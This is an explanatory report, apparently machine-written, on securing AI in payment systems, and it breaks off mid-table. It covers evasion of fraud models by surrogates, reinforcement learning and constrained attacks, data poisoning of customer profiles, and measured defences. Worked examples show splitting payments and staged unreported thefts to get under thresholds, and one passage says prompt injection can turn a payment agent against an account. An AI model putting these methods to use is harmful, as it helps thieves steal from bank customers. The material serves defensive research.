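# Cybersecurity of AI Systems in Payment Processing and Critical Digital Infrastructure

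## How a payment is processed and where AI is used

Banks, card networks and payment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to score transactions for fraud, check customers' identities, look for money laundering and answer questions. Some now let AI systems make payments on a customer's behalf. Securing these systems means protecting them from people who want to make them fail, or to steal money or data through them. Much of that work is ordinary computer security, since an AI system is software on a server. But an attacker can often change what an AI system does without breaking into anything, by submitting a carefully chosen purchase, photograph or sentence. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into it or take something out. In payments, many of these points are along the route the money takes.

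### A card payment, step by step

Suppose a customer buys a $160 pair of headphones online by card. The payment involves the customer, the merchant, the acquirer (the bank or processor that handles card payments for the merchant) and the issuer (the bank that gave the customer the card). This arrangement is commonly called the four-party model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins in retail payments, uses the term and gives Worldpay, Stripe and Adyen as examples of acquirers. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard links acquirers to issuers and sets the rules they follow.

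The first stage is authorisation. The merchant's checkout sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which forwards a request through the network to the issuer. The issuer approves or declines, and the reply returns by the same route, usually within a couple of seconds. No money moves at this stage. In clearing, often within a day, the acquirer submits the final transaction records and the network calculates what each bank owes. In settlement, the issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the merchant, less fees. The customer can still dispute the payment for weeks or months. If the dispute succeeds, the card payment is reversed. These reversals, called chargebacks, are a main source of the labels used to train fraud models.

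A fraud model scores how likely each transaction is to be fraudulent, and several of the parties to a purchase may each run one. On the merchant's side, Stripe gives payments made through its checkout page a bot score, which estimates how likely it is that a malicious bot made them. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) reports that Visa, a card network, processes more than 300 billion transactions a year and uses more than 100 machine-learning models. One of these models supports Visa's stand-in service, which approves or declines payments when an issuer's own systems are unavailable. If an attack takes an issuer offline, its cards may therefore still work, with Visa's model deciding which payments to approve.

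*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring step at Ant International, a payment company that serves merchants in Asia and elsewhere. Every card payment triggers one request. A feature platform retrieves the past transactions of the user, the card and the device, which takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and computes further inputs from the current payment. It also looks up a summary of the user's links to other users, which Ant prepares in advance. The model returns a score in about 47 milliseconds on average. A separate system then combines the score with fixed rules and issues the decision. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds, which is far too short for a person to review the payment.

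Many fraud models depend heavily on aggregated features, which are inputs computed from several past transactions, such as a customer's average spending over 30 days. Data scientists have traditionally designed these features by hand. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) gives the example of a feature that detects a sudden spike in someone's purchases.

### AI around the purchase

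Before the customer could buy anything, a bank had to open an account and confirm the customer's identity. Banks call this confirmation a know-your-customer check, and AI now does much of the work of comparing faces with identity documents. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, describes a digital bank that also analyses the backgrounds of customers' facial images. Similar backgrounds behind different faces can help the bank find whoever controls a group of mule accounts, which criminals use to pass on stolen money.

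After the payment, monitoring systems search for patterns that suggest money laundering, and some larger institutions use generative AI to write up the investigations. Chatbots handle routine queries, and in some cases payments and loan requests. AI is also used less visibly at settlement, where each bank needs enough money on hand through the day to meet its payments as they fall due. Aldasoro and Desai (2026), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, assessed how far generative models can help with this intraday liquidity management.

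The newest component is the AI agent, a language model that can use tools and take actions, such as querying an account or sending a payment. In 2026 Stripe opened Link, a consumer wallet with more than 250 million users, to agents that pay on their users' behalf. By contrast, JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Agent payment protocols offer a signed record of what the user authorised as an alternative to sharing the card number.

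### Why instant transfers are harder to protect

An instant bank transfer, such as one through Brazil's Pix or Britain's Faster Payments, takes a shorter route. The payer instructs a bank, which sends the payment through a central system, and the payee can spend the money seconds later, at any hour. A card payment takes days to settle after authorisation and can be reversed through a chargeback as a last resort, but the sending bank has only a few seconds to stop a fraudulent instant transfer. After that, it can usually recover only money still in the receiving account, and thieves tend to move it on quickly.

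The model also often has worse evidence to work with. In many transfer scams, victims send the money themselves after a convincing phone call or message, so the device, password and location are all genuine.

Wire transfers and ACH, the American system for batches of bank transfers, raise a similar timing problem because fraud teams can investigate only a limited number of payments before the money leaves. *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) therefore proposes judging a model by how many fraudulent dollars it flags on each type of payment.

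### From a score to a decision

A firm has to choose the score at which it will block a payment. Let p be the probability that the payment is fraudulent, C_fp the cost of blocking a good payment and C_fn the cost of passing a bad one. Blocking is a mistake only if the payment was good, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Passing is a mistake only if the payment was bad, so its expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

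p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

For the headphones, suppose that blocking a genuine purchase costs $20 in lost profit and customer annoyance, and that passing a fraudulent one costs $180, the price plus $20 of administration. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 180), or 0.10. At p = 0.06, the expected cost is $18.80 for blocking and $10.80 for passing, so the firm should let the payment through. At p = 0.15, blocking costs $17 and passing costs $27 on average, so the firm should block the payment.

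An attacker can therefore succeed by lowering the score from 0.15 to 0.09, even if the purchase still looks suspicious. The rule also assumes that the score is a true probability, but many models are better at ranking payments by risk than at estimating the chance of fraud. The merchant bears the loss in some frauds and the issuer in others, so two firms can reasonably reach different decisions on the same purchase. In practice, a firm can often ask the customer to confirm the purchase instead of approving or declining it outright.

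Some firms set a quota instead. Ant, for example, intervenes on the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. In a trial without interventions, Han and colleagues found that this top 0.5% contained 29.79% of the fraudulent transactions under the new model, compared with 7.39% under an older one. The new model still left about 70% of fraudulent transactions outside the top 0.5%. A strict quota also makes the treatment of each payment depend on how other payments score, so a burst of crude fraud could in principle use up the quota and let subtler fraud through.

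### How far adoption has gone

In a qualitative assessment, the Financial Stability Board judges that AI adoption in finance has accelerated since 2024 and that payment providers are among the more advanced users, along with internationally active banks and large trading firms. Payment firms use AI most in customer-facing work such as onboarding, checking identities and analysing behaviour for signs of risk. Institutions of many sizes use machine learning against payment fraud. Banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because complex models are hard to explain.

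PYMNTS reported in *Nearly 9 in 10 Card Issuers Turn to AI to Stop Fraud* (2026) that 89% of surveyed card issuers, including some that already use AI, plan to adopt it or expand its use for fraud prevention.

At one bank in the consultation, an AI agent looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and proposes rules to catch them. It has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the Financial Stability Board credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. Human analysts approve each rule before it takes effect, which is an important safeguard because fraudsters produce part of the data the agent works from.

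The larger change since 2025 is the payment foundation model, a single large model that a firm trains on raw transaction histories and then adapts to many tasks. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting, reports that Visa trained its model, TREASURE, on six billion card transactions. Yeh and colleagues found that TREASURE improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems then in production. Stripe trained its model on tens of billions of transactions. Stripe's detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses, in which thieves try out stolen card numbers, rose by 64%. At the digital bank Revolut, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, applied one family of models to both fraud detection and credit scoring. They trained those models on 24 billion events from 26 million users, according to *CADENCE*.

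More such models followed in the autumn of 2026. PYMNTS, in *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026), described a single JPMorgan model for fraud detection, authorisation prediction and payment retries. It improved fraud detection by up to 85.5% on cards and by 27.4% on ACH transfers compared with the bank's specialised models. The Indian processor Razorpay trained its Vulcan model on 4 billion payments, according to a company release in Business Standard, *8x More International Card Fraud Stopped* (2026). The British bank Starling has trained a model on 15 billion transactions and plans to deploy it in 2027, according to *EventGPT* (2026), a paper on modelling bank customers' histories.

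These percentages are not comparable because each firm measured against its own earlier systems. Ant's test is the most informative because it randomly assigned live payments to the new model or to older ones. Over four months, the new model's loss rate was 37.88% lower than that of the company's gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, but none of the models intervened during the first eight weeks. Once their scores began to decide card payments, the new model's chargeback rate was 28.28% lower, which is the better guide to its effect.

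None of these figures measures resistance to an attacker who has studied the model. Mastercard currently maintains thousands of separate models, as Flinter notes, and hopes that its foundation model will greatly reduce the number. This consolidation may make some attacks more rewarding, because a weakness in a shared model could affect many markets or tasks instead of one.

### The infrastructure underneath

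Critical digital infrastructure consists of shared services that other essential services rely on to store, process and exchange data. It includes cloud computing and the data centres that house it, telecoms networks, and internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to one another. It also includes the domain name system, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to users.

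The headphone purchase can involve all of these. The customer's phone needs a telecoms network and a domain name lookup to find the shop. A content delivery network may supply the page, and the checkout may run in a cloud data centre and reach the acquirer through an internet exchange. A failure in any of these can stop the sale even if every bank involved is working normally.

AI makes payment processing more dependent on computing infrastructure. Ant's model runs on specialised graphics processors, and the fraud agent in the Financial Stability Board's case study runs on a cloud platform. If a model's score arrives too late, the firm must decline the payment, let it through, or fall back on simpler rules. An attacker who can delay the score may do so to have a payment checked by the simpler rules instead.

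### What a learned component adds, and the routes of attack

A fraud model learns most of its behaviour from data, so developers cannot trace most of its decisions to a specific line of code, as they could with a rule that rejects payments with a negative amount. Correcting a mistake usually means changing the data and training the model again. Developers also cannot list the model's errors in advance, because there are far too many possible purchase histories to test. Instead, they estimate an error rate from past transactions, but this is a poor guide to how often the model will fail when someone deliberately chooses inputs it gets wrong.

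Outsiders are well placed to do the picking, because they supply much of what these systems read.

| AI component | When it runs | What outsiders supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | During authorisation | Amount, merchant, device, timing, and the account's history |
| Money-laundering monitoring | Mostly after the payment | The pattern of transfers between accounts |
| Identity check | When an account opens | Selfies, video, identity documents |
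| Customer assistant | At any time | Messages and uploaded files |
| Paying agent | During shopping | Web pages, product listings, sellers' messages |
| Liquidity management | During settlement | The timing and size of incoming payments |

Inputs are therefore the most direct route of attack. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a brute-force version in which fraudsters make purchases on many stolen cards, accept that the bank will block some of them, and learn from the rest what the model classifies as genuine.

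A slower attack is data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Lunghi and colleagues consider this very difficult for outside fraudsters because a production system handles so many genuine transactions every day.

Tools and permissions matter most for agents and assistants. An attacker can use prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions, to use the model's tools and permissions. An assistant that can only read an account might leak the account's contents, and one that can also send payments might empty the account.

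The remaining route is through suppliers. Banks buy or borrow models, datasets, software libraries and computing power. The G7 Cyber Expert Group warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2025) that a compromise of any of these could introduce weaknesses into the defences of firms that rely on them. Suppliers can also do damage by accident. The Financial Stability Board notes that they may change a product's underlying model without adequate notice.

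Attackers' most obvious goal is theft, but they may also want to disrupt the service or obtain customer records or the model itself. They can cause disruption by making a fraud model flag so many honest customers that the service becomes unusable. Disclosure of information about the model can also help with theft. An attacker who collects enough of a model's decisions can train a surrogate model, a copy that imitates the hidden original, and test fraudulent payments on it without risking stolen cards.

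## Changing transactions to get past fraud detection

A thief with a stolen card or a hijacked bank account still has to make a payment that the fraud model will let through. Evasion is the search for one. Call the fraud as the thief first planned it x, and an altered version x′. The altered payment must be a valid record, with a positive amount and a card type that exists, and the thief must be able to produce it. Its score must fall below the bank's blocking threshold, and it must still bring in more money than it costs. In symbols, the thief looks for an x′ such that

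x′ ∈ F(x), f(x′) < τ and g(x′) − c(x, x′) > 0

where F(x) is the set of valid payments within the thief's reach, f is the model's score, τ is the threshold, g is the gain and c is the cost of making the change.

The condition about money follows *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022). Earlier research, mostly on images, required the change to be too small for a person to notice. Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement makes little sense for payments. There is no clear way to judge whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, but it costs the thief money. Raising the amount from $200 to $2,000 is a large change, but the thief gains much more if the payment still passes.

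### Splitting one payment into three

Suppose a thief wants to take $900 from a customer who has made no other payments that day. A simple fraud model gives one risk point for every $100 in the payment and two points for each earlier payment in the past 24 hours. It blocks any payment that scores more than 6.

| Payment | Points for amount | Points for frequency | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
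| Single payment of $900 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Blocked |
| First of three, $300 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Approved |
| Second of three, $300 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Approved |
| Third of three, $300 | 3 | 4 | 7 | Blocked |

Splitting the payment lowers the score for the amount but raises the score for frequency, and the thief gets $600. A thief who knew the formula could get all $900 by sending $550 and then $350, since each of those payments scores 5.5. Waiting a day between payments would remove the frequency points but give the customer more time to notice the theft. Waiting helps less against real models, which count payments over several periods at once, often ranging from one hour to 30 days.

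### Why attacks on image models do not carry over

Most methods for finding evasive inputs come from image recognition, where an attacker can change any pixel independently and almost any combination of pixel values is still an image. A payment record allows far fewer changes. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, describes the main restrictions. Some fields, such as date of birth, cannot change, and others accept only certain values. Fields can also depend on one another, as when a total must equal the sum of its parts.

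Attack algorithms built for images do not account for which values are valid or which fields an attacker can edit. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021), a study from Sony, adapted three of them to fraud detection and tested them on public data about German loan applications, treating the risky applications as frauds. Before the researchers added rules about valid values, 87% of the values that one algorithm produced were impossible. The software also treated any score below 0.5 as a pass, although the model's threshold was 0.192. None of the attacks worked until the researchers corrected the threshold. All three algorithms then succeeded every time, even when restricted to valid values and to fields an applicant could edit. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

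Aggregated features are harder for a thief to change. An algorithm might calculate that a fraudulent payment would pass if the card had made 12 payments in the past 24 hours instead of 5, but the thief cannot type in that number. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) points out that changing it would require moving several other payments into the 24-hour window, and that each move would alter other features too. Often no set of real payments produces the combination the algorithm calculated. The thief also cannot see some inputs, such as the number of recent frauds at a particular shop's card terminal.

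Fraudsters have one advantage over attackers of image models: investigators look at only a few of the most suspicious payments, so most frauds need to fool only the automatic checks. But fraudsters get worse feedback. An image attacker can usually query a model thousands of times and get a reliable answer each time, whereas a fraudster whose payment goes through may find the card blocked later, after an investigator has reviewed the payment.

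### What approvals and declines give away

A fraudster learns from each approval or decline which side of the threshold a payment fell on. If a card is approved for $300 at one shop and declined for $400 a minute later, its limit is probably between those amounts, although the first payment changed the card's history and may have affected the second decision. With enough of these results, the fraudster can train a surrogate model and send the bank only the payments that the model rates most likely to be approved.

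In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on three models that detect attacks on computer networks. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the probabilities each model returned. They then used this copy to search for harmful changes in 50 steps, and tried the resulting changes on the original. In most settings, this worked better than random changes of the same size. However, their attacker had two large advantages over a card thief. The target returned exact probabilities, whereas a checkout returns only a yes or no, and the attacker could change every feature.

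An attacker can also train the surrogate without querying the target, using old or leaked transactions, possibly from another bank. This can work because evasive inputs often transfer from one model to another. Models trained on similar data for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between fraud and genuine payments, and to rely on the same features. Researchers measure transfer by calculating what share of the inputs that fooled the surrogate also fool the target.

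### Early tests on banks' data

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the first detailed tests of this kind. The researchers used two sets of real bank transfers, each from more than 50,000 customers of the same banking group. The data contained no known frauds, so they added artificial ones based on common schemes. Their simulated thief had malware on the victim's device and could see about a month of past transfers, but could choose only the amount and timing of each new one. The thief tested each planned transfer on a surrogate model and sent only those that the model classified as genuine.

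The study compared a white-box attack, in which the thief knows everything about the model, with black-box attacks, in which the thief cannot see inside it. In the most restricted black-box attack, the thief trained a surrogate model on data about two years older than the bank's and had to guess which features the bank used. The thief's plans ranged from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to 5 transfers of €15,000.

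In that version, 60% to 63% of the transfers got past a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. The rate was 85% to 89% against a neural network and 98% to 100% against logistic regression, a much simpler model. The logistic regression result is less impressive than it looks, because that model caught only 46% of the ordinary artificial frauds.

The thief would also have risked being caught, because the random forest flagged at least one transfer in 68% to 93% of the attacks on individual customers. The reported losses probably overstate what a thief could keep, because they include every transfer that passed, even if the bank flagged another from the same account. In one test, Carminati and colleagues counted €339,544 as stolen although every attack had been detected.

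Partial knowledge of the bank's system helped the thief little. Against the neural network, knowing how the bank computed its features changed the evasion rate from 85–89% to 85–93%. Full knowledge raised the rate to 100% against every detector, because the thief could test each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and send only those that passed. With €15,000 transfers against the random forest, the thief stole slightly less with full knowledge than with none (€7.7 million compared with €8.1 million) but triggered no alarms.

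Cartella and colleagues provide rare evidence from a production system, which they do not identify. They used a surrogate model to create 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original frauds and accepted 6 automatically, a success rate of 13.6%, far below the 100% they achieved when their algorithms could query the target model directly. If each attempt used up one stolen card and each success was worth $160, the attack would still be profitable whenever a card cost less than about $22, the average return per attempt.

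### Attacks from 2025

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither a surrogate model nor a stolen dataset. The attack divides each transaction into features the thief controls, such as the amount; features the thief knows but cannot change; and features the thief cannot see, such as the card's history. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the controllable values, submits the payment, and receives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Over many attempts, it learns which choices tend to work. Since the thief may lose a card with each failure, the program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that have succeeded.

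The most realistic test used synthetic card data with features that keep their real meaning. When the program could neither see nor control anything computed from the customer's or the terminal's history, the results depended heavily on the detector:

| Detector | Average success over first 300 frauds | Over first 1,000 | Over first 4,000 | Best imitation of genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
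| Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained little from 4,000 attempts, about 2,880 of which would have failed. Against the neural network, only about 60 of the first 300 attempts failed, a failure rate that an organised group with a supply of stolen cards might well accept. The two detectors had almost identical accuracy on ordinary data, so a bank could not have discovered this difference through normal testing.

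The experiment favors the attacker in some ways. The program gets an immediate and final answer after every attempt, and the detectors were trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, unlike real card traffic. But the experiment used the same settings throughout, and a determined attacker could probably tune the program further.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report more alarming figures in *Foe for Fraud*, but the figures are weaker evidence of what a thief could do. They used a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With full access to a logistic regression model, they shifted each feature by a fixed amount in whichever direction increased the model's error. The share of frauds the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave 36 of the successful examples to a random forest trained on the same data, and 34 (94%)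 fooled it too.

The altered records may not match any real payments. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers replaced 28 of its 30 features with mathematical mixtures of the original fields, and no fraudster can shift these mixtures one by one. In the researchers' printed example, every feature moves by about 2.2. A thief could easily lower the amount from $19.73 to $17.53 (taking the units as dollars), but could not control the 28 mixtures in the same way. The result shows that weaknesses can carry over between quite different types of model, but not that 94% of real evasive payments would do so.

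### FraudBench

By 2026 it was clear that results depended a great deal on what researchers let the attacker change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by running the same attack on the same models under different rules, called protocols.

The researchers used four datasets: the European card data; IEEE-CIS, with 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent; Sparkov, with about 1.3 million simulated card payments; and LCLD, with 1.34 million loans from the American lender Lending Club. LCLD covers loan defaults rather than payments or fraud, but they included it because its fields obey strict arithmetic rules and it separates what borrowers report from what institutions record about them.

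The main attack was a white-box one against a neural network. In each of ten steps, it altered the features in the direction that most increased the model's error, and no feature could move by more than 0.1 on a standardised scale. The protocols differ in how they treat invalid records:

- **Protocol A** lets the attack change anything, and keeps all the results.
- **Protocol B** runs the same attack and then throws away the invalid records.
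- **Protocol C1** repairs the record after every step, so that the search continues from a valid point. The researchers call this projection.
- **Protocol C2** adds a mutability mask, a list of the fields that the attacker can edit. All other fields stay frozen throughout.

A loan shows why the repair matters. The monthly instalment on a loan of size L, with monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, must be

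L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

The monthly instalment on a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month is $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,000 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid and Protocol B discards it. Under C1, the program resets the instalment to $298.93 and continues. For payment data, the repair is mostly to categories. An attack may produce a card that is 60% Visa and 40% Mastercard, and projection turns it back into a Visa.

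The table gives the average number of attacks that changed the model's prediction and also produced a valid record.

| Protocol | LCLD (loan default) | IEEE-CIS (online payments) | Sparkov (simulated card payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no constraints | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: invalid records removed afterwards | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C1: projection during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| C2: projection and frozen fields | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

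On the loan data, with a test set of roughly 27,000 loans, valid successes rose from 3.7 to 2,832.3 once the search was constrained by the rules from the start. A tester who used Protocol B would have found almost nothing to worry about, but only because the attack was bad at producing valid records.

The published rates suggest that freezing fields helped the attack on LCLD by keeping the altered records valid. C1 and C2 each changed about 2,830 predictions, so the fields that borrowers control were enough to fool the model. But only 73% of the altered records were valid under C1, compared with all of them under C2. The projection step repaired only the instalment, and freezing the institution's own fields probably stopped the attack from breaking other rules, such as the one that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

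On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields had the opposite effect. Projection raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, but this fell to 4.3 when the attack could no longer change fields outside a fraudster's control. The model's PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranks rare cases such as fraud, was 0.433 without an attack, 0.075 under Protocol A and 0.412 under C2. The model evidently drew much of its useful information from fields that the attacker could not edit.

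Zeng and colleagues count any changed prediction, so the loan total may include good loans that the attack made look bad. The loan model was also weak before the attack, with a PR-AUC of 0.308 when random ranking would score about 0.20. The benchmark treats each record as a separate row in a table, so it cannot measure what a fraudster might achieve over several payments by gradually changing a card's history.

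The researchers did not run C1 or C2 with the black-box attack they used to compare model types. This is a significant gap because many payment firms use gradient-boosted trees, on which the white-box attack does not work. Under Protocol A on IEEE-CIS, the neural network resisted the black-box attack best and XGBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, resisted it worst. Under Protocol B, the order was reversed. A bank could therefore choose a different model depending on which protocol it used.

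### Do these attacks assume too much?

Lunghi and colleagues (2023) argued that standard attacks assume knowledge and freedom that card fraudsters do not have. Fraudsters face hidden features and delayed feedback. They also have a limited number of cards, each of which costs money, and automatic checks limit how often they can try. Banks also retrain their models as customers' habits change, so what a fraudster has learned may soon be out of date. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Lunghi tested common attacks and found that they worked poorly for these reasons, but concluded that attackers can still succeed with methods designed to evade fraud detection.

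For payments, the later results mostly support this objection. The fall from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS is the clearest evidence, since the only difference was what the attacker could edit. The high transfer rate in *Foe for Fraud* relied on changes that no thief could make, and the thief in the 2020 bank study needed both malware and a bank's transaction data.

But a fraudster can sometimes get around a frozen field without editing it. Melo and colleagues at the fraud-detection company Feedzai found that one of the most effective changes was to use another stolen card, so that the counts and totals attached to the old card start afresh. A mutability mask would treat those totals as beyond the attacker's control, although anyone with a second card can replace them. The neural network in the FRAUD-RLA experiment also failed quickly against an attacker who could see none of the card's history.

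The number of cards therefore matters more than access to the model's code. Lunghi and colleagues noted that an attacker with unlimited cards could use each one only once while studying the model, so delayed feedback would be much less of an obstacle. It is still unclear how many cards a real attack would need. The FRAUD-RLA results suggest from a few hundred to more than 4,000, depending on the detector, when the attacker gets instant answers. None of these experiments tested an attacker who has to wait for an investigator's decision.

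Banks that underestimate evasion leave themselves open to the first group that does it well. But overestimating it may lead them to accept a less accurate model, with more false alarms and missed ordinary frauds, to stop attacks that rarely happen.

### Defences that researchers have measured

The best-supported defence is adversarial training. Developers attack their own model, add the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, and train the model further. They repeat this until the model stops improving.

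The Feedzai study is the most relevant test because it used about 34 million real online card payments and handled aggregated features properly. When the simulated attacker changed an amount or a time, the program also updated or estimated the totals that depended on it. Each change carried a penalty from 0 to 100, based on interviews with fraud experts. The penalty was 3 for disguising the network connection, up to 26 for changing the amount, and 49 for switching to a completely different card.

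Without adversarial training, moderate attacks reduced the model's performance by about 30%, and very aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but it made the model perform 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments. That drawback matters for a bank that faces ordinary fraud every day and evasion only occasionally. The attacks in the final test also came from the same family as those in training, so the model may be less well protected against a new method.

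FraudBench compared adversarial training with two other defences. The table shows PR-AUC. Protocol C2 restricts the attacker on every dataset except the European card data, which has no meaningful rules to enforce.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Adversarial training | Input clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
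| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on the three datasets with realistic constraints. On two of them, the defended model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without one, which is a little suspicious. Perhaps the extra training simply produced a better model, but it may also have blocked this particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. Testing with other constrained attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

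Input clipping replaces extreme values with less extreme ones before they reach the model. FraudBench set the limit at three standard deviations from the average. The attack moved each feature by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so clipping could hardly have stopped it. Clipping may also have removed useful information about genuinely unusual payments, which would explain why performance fell on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

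An ensemble averages the scores of several models, in the hope that an attack on one will fail against the others. Zeng and colleagues tested an ensemble of logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network. It did best on the European card data, although results there varied widely between runs because there were so few frauds. It did badly on the other datasets, and on IEEE-CIS it scored far below the single neural network. They treat this more as a comparison of model types than as a test of a defence, but the results give banks little reason to rely on averaging alone.

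Kireev and colleagues found that defences that treat every fraud as equally important can make a model weaker against attackers who care more about some frauds than others. Models trained against profit-seeking attackers held up well against both these attackers and those who value all frauds equally. For a payment firm, this means putting more of the training effort into the frauds worth the most to a thief.

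## Corrupting the data that fraud models learn from

A fraud that gets past a bank's model can affect the next version of that model. Unless someone reports the theft, the bank records the payment as genuine and later trains on it. A patient thief could use this to train the model to accept larger thefts, which would be a form of data poisoning.

### How a payment becomes a training example

The model scores each payment, and the bank passes or blocks it. An investigator may review a blocked payment and confirm it as fraud or clear it. The bank usually treats a passed payment as genuine unless the customer disputes it, perhaps weeks later. The payment and its label, fraud or genuine, then join the data on which the bank retrains its model. The main experiments on poisoning assume that the bank retrains every one or two weeks, before many disputes arrive. The training data can therefore include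 thefts labelled as genuine because customers have not noticed them yet.

Outsiders can influence this loop only by doing what customers and merchants can do. Only an insider or someone who has broken into the bank's systems can change the stored records.

| Stage | What an outsider can do | What requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Make a fraudulent payment that passes and goes unreported | Add records of payments that never happened |
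| History | Open sham accounts or a sham shop and build up an ordinary-looking record | Edit the feature store, the database of computed features |
| Label | Dispute honest purchases so that the bank records them as fraud | Change labels directly |
| Retraining | Time payments to fall just before it | Alter the data pipeline or training code |

False disputes could do a lot of damage because fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent. If customers falsely disputed another 100 payments, half of the payments labelled as fraud would be genuine. By contrast, 100 unreported thefts would make up only about 1% of the payments labelled as genuine. But each false dispute requires a real purchase, and a bank can investigate customers who dispute too often. The experiments below study unreported thefts and direct changes to the data, so the evidence that false disputes are dangerous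 is still mostly theoretical.

### Poisoning a customer's profile

A thief can benefit from poisoned data before any retraining takes place. Suppose a customer has made 50 payments with a mean of £40 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of £20. A £300 payment is then (300 − 40) / 20, or 13 deviations above the mean. Now a thief makes ten payments of £200 from the account, and nobody reports them. The new mean and deviation are

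mean = (50 × 40 + 10 × 200) / 60 ≈ £67

deviation = √[(50 × (40² + 20²) + 10 × 200²) / 60 − 66.7²] ≈ £62

The same £300 payment is now less than 4 deviations above the mean.

The bank might still block the first £200 payment, which is 8 standard deviations above the original mean. It would be safer for the thief to build up in steps. If the bank blocks anything more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, the thief can start with ten payments of £120, which raise the limit to about £193. Ten payments of £190 then raise it to about £304, so the £300 payment passes. But the first 20 payments total £3,100, and the customer might notice any of them.

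The stolen payments leave the model unchanged but alter the customer's profile, which updates as soon as the bank adds a new payment to the history. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, change only when the bank retrains it, but poisoned weights can affect every customer. The bank can correct a profile by removing the stolen payments from the history, but it has to retrain the model to correct poisoned weights.

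### The Milan experiment

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), from Politecnico di Milano, reports the most detailed test of this kind of attack. The test used real transfers from an Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15. The data contained very few real frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones until about 1% of the transfers were fraudulent.

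The simulated bank trained six detectors on the later data. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates fraud from genuine payments with a single boundary. Another combined a random forest with a neural network that looks for unusual records. The thief trained a surrogate model on the earlier data.

The thief had access to the accounts of 30 customers. As in the 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues, the thief tested each transfer on the surrogate before sending it. If the surrogate rejected a transfer, the thief lowered the amount until the surrogate accepted it or the theft was no longer worthwhile. On average, the surrogate rejected nine out of ten transfers it tested. If the bank flagged a transfer, it froze that customer's account. Each attack lasted up to two months, with retraining every week or every two weeks. After each retraining, the thief tried to steal more.

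The table gives the black-box results for the greediest of three strategies when the bank retrains its fraud model every two weeks. A victim counts as "protected" if the bank flagged at least one of the thief's transfers from the victim's account.

| Detector | Stolen, no defence | Victims protected | Stolen, with defence | Victims protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | €62,549 | 84% | €54,517 | 90% |
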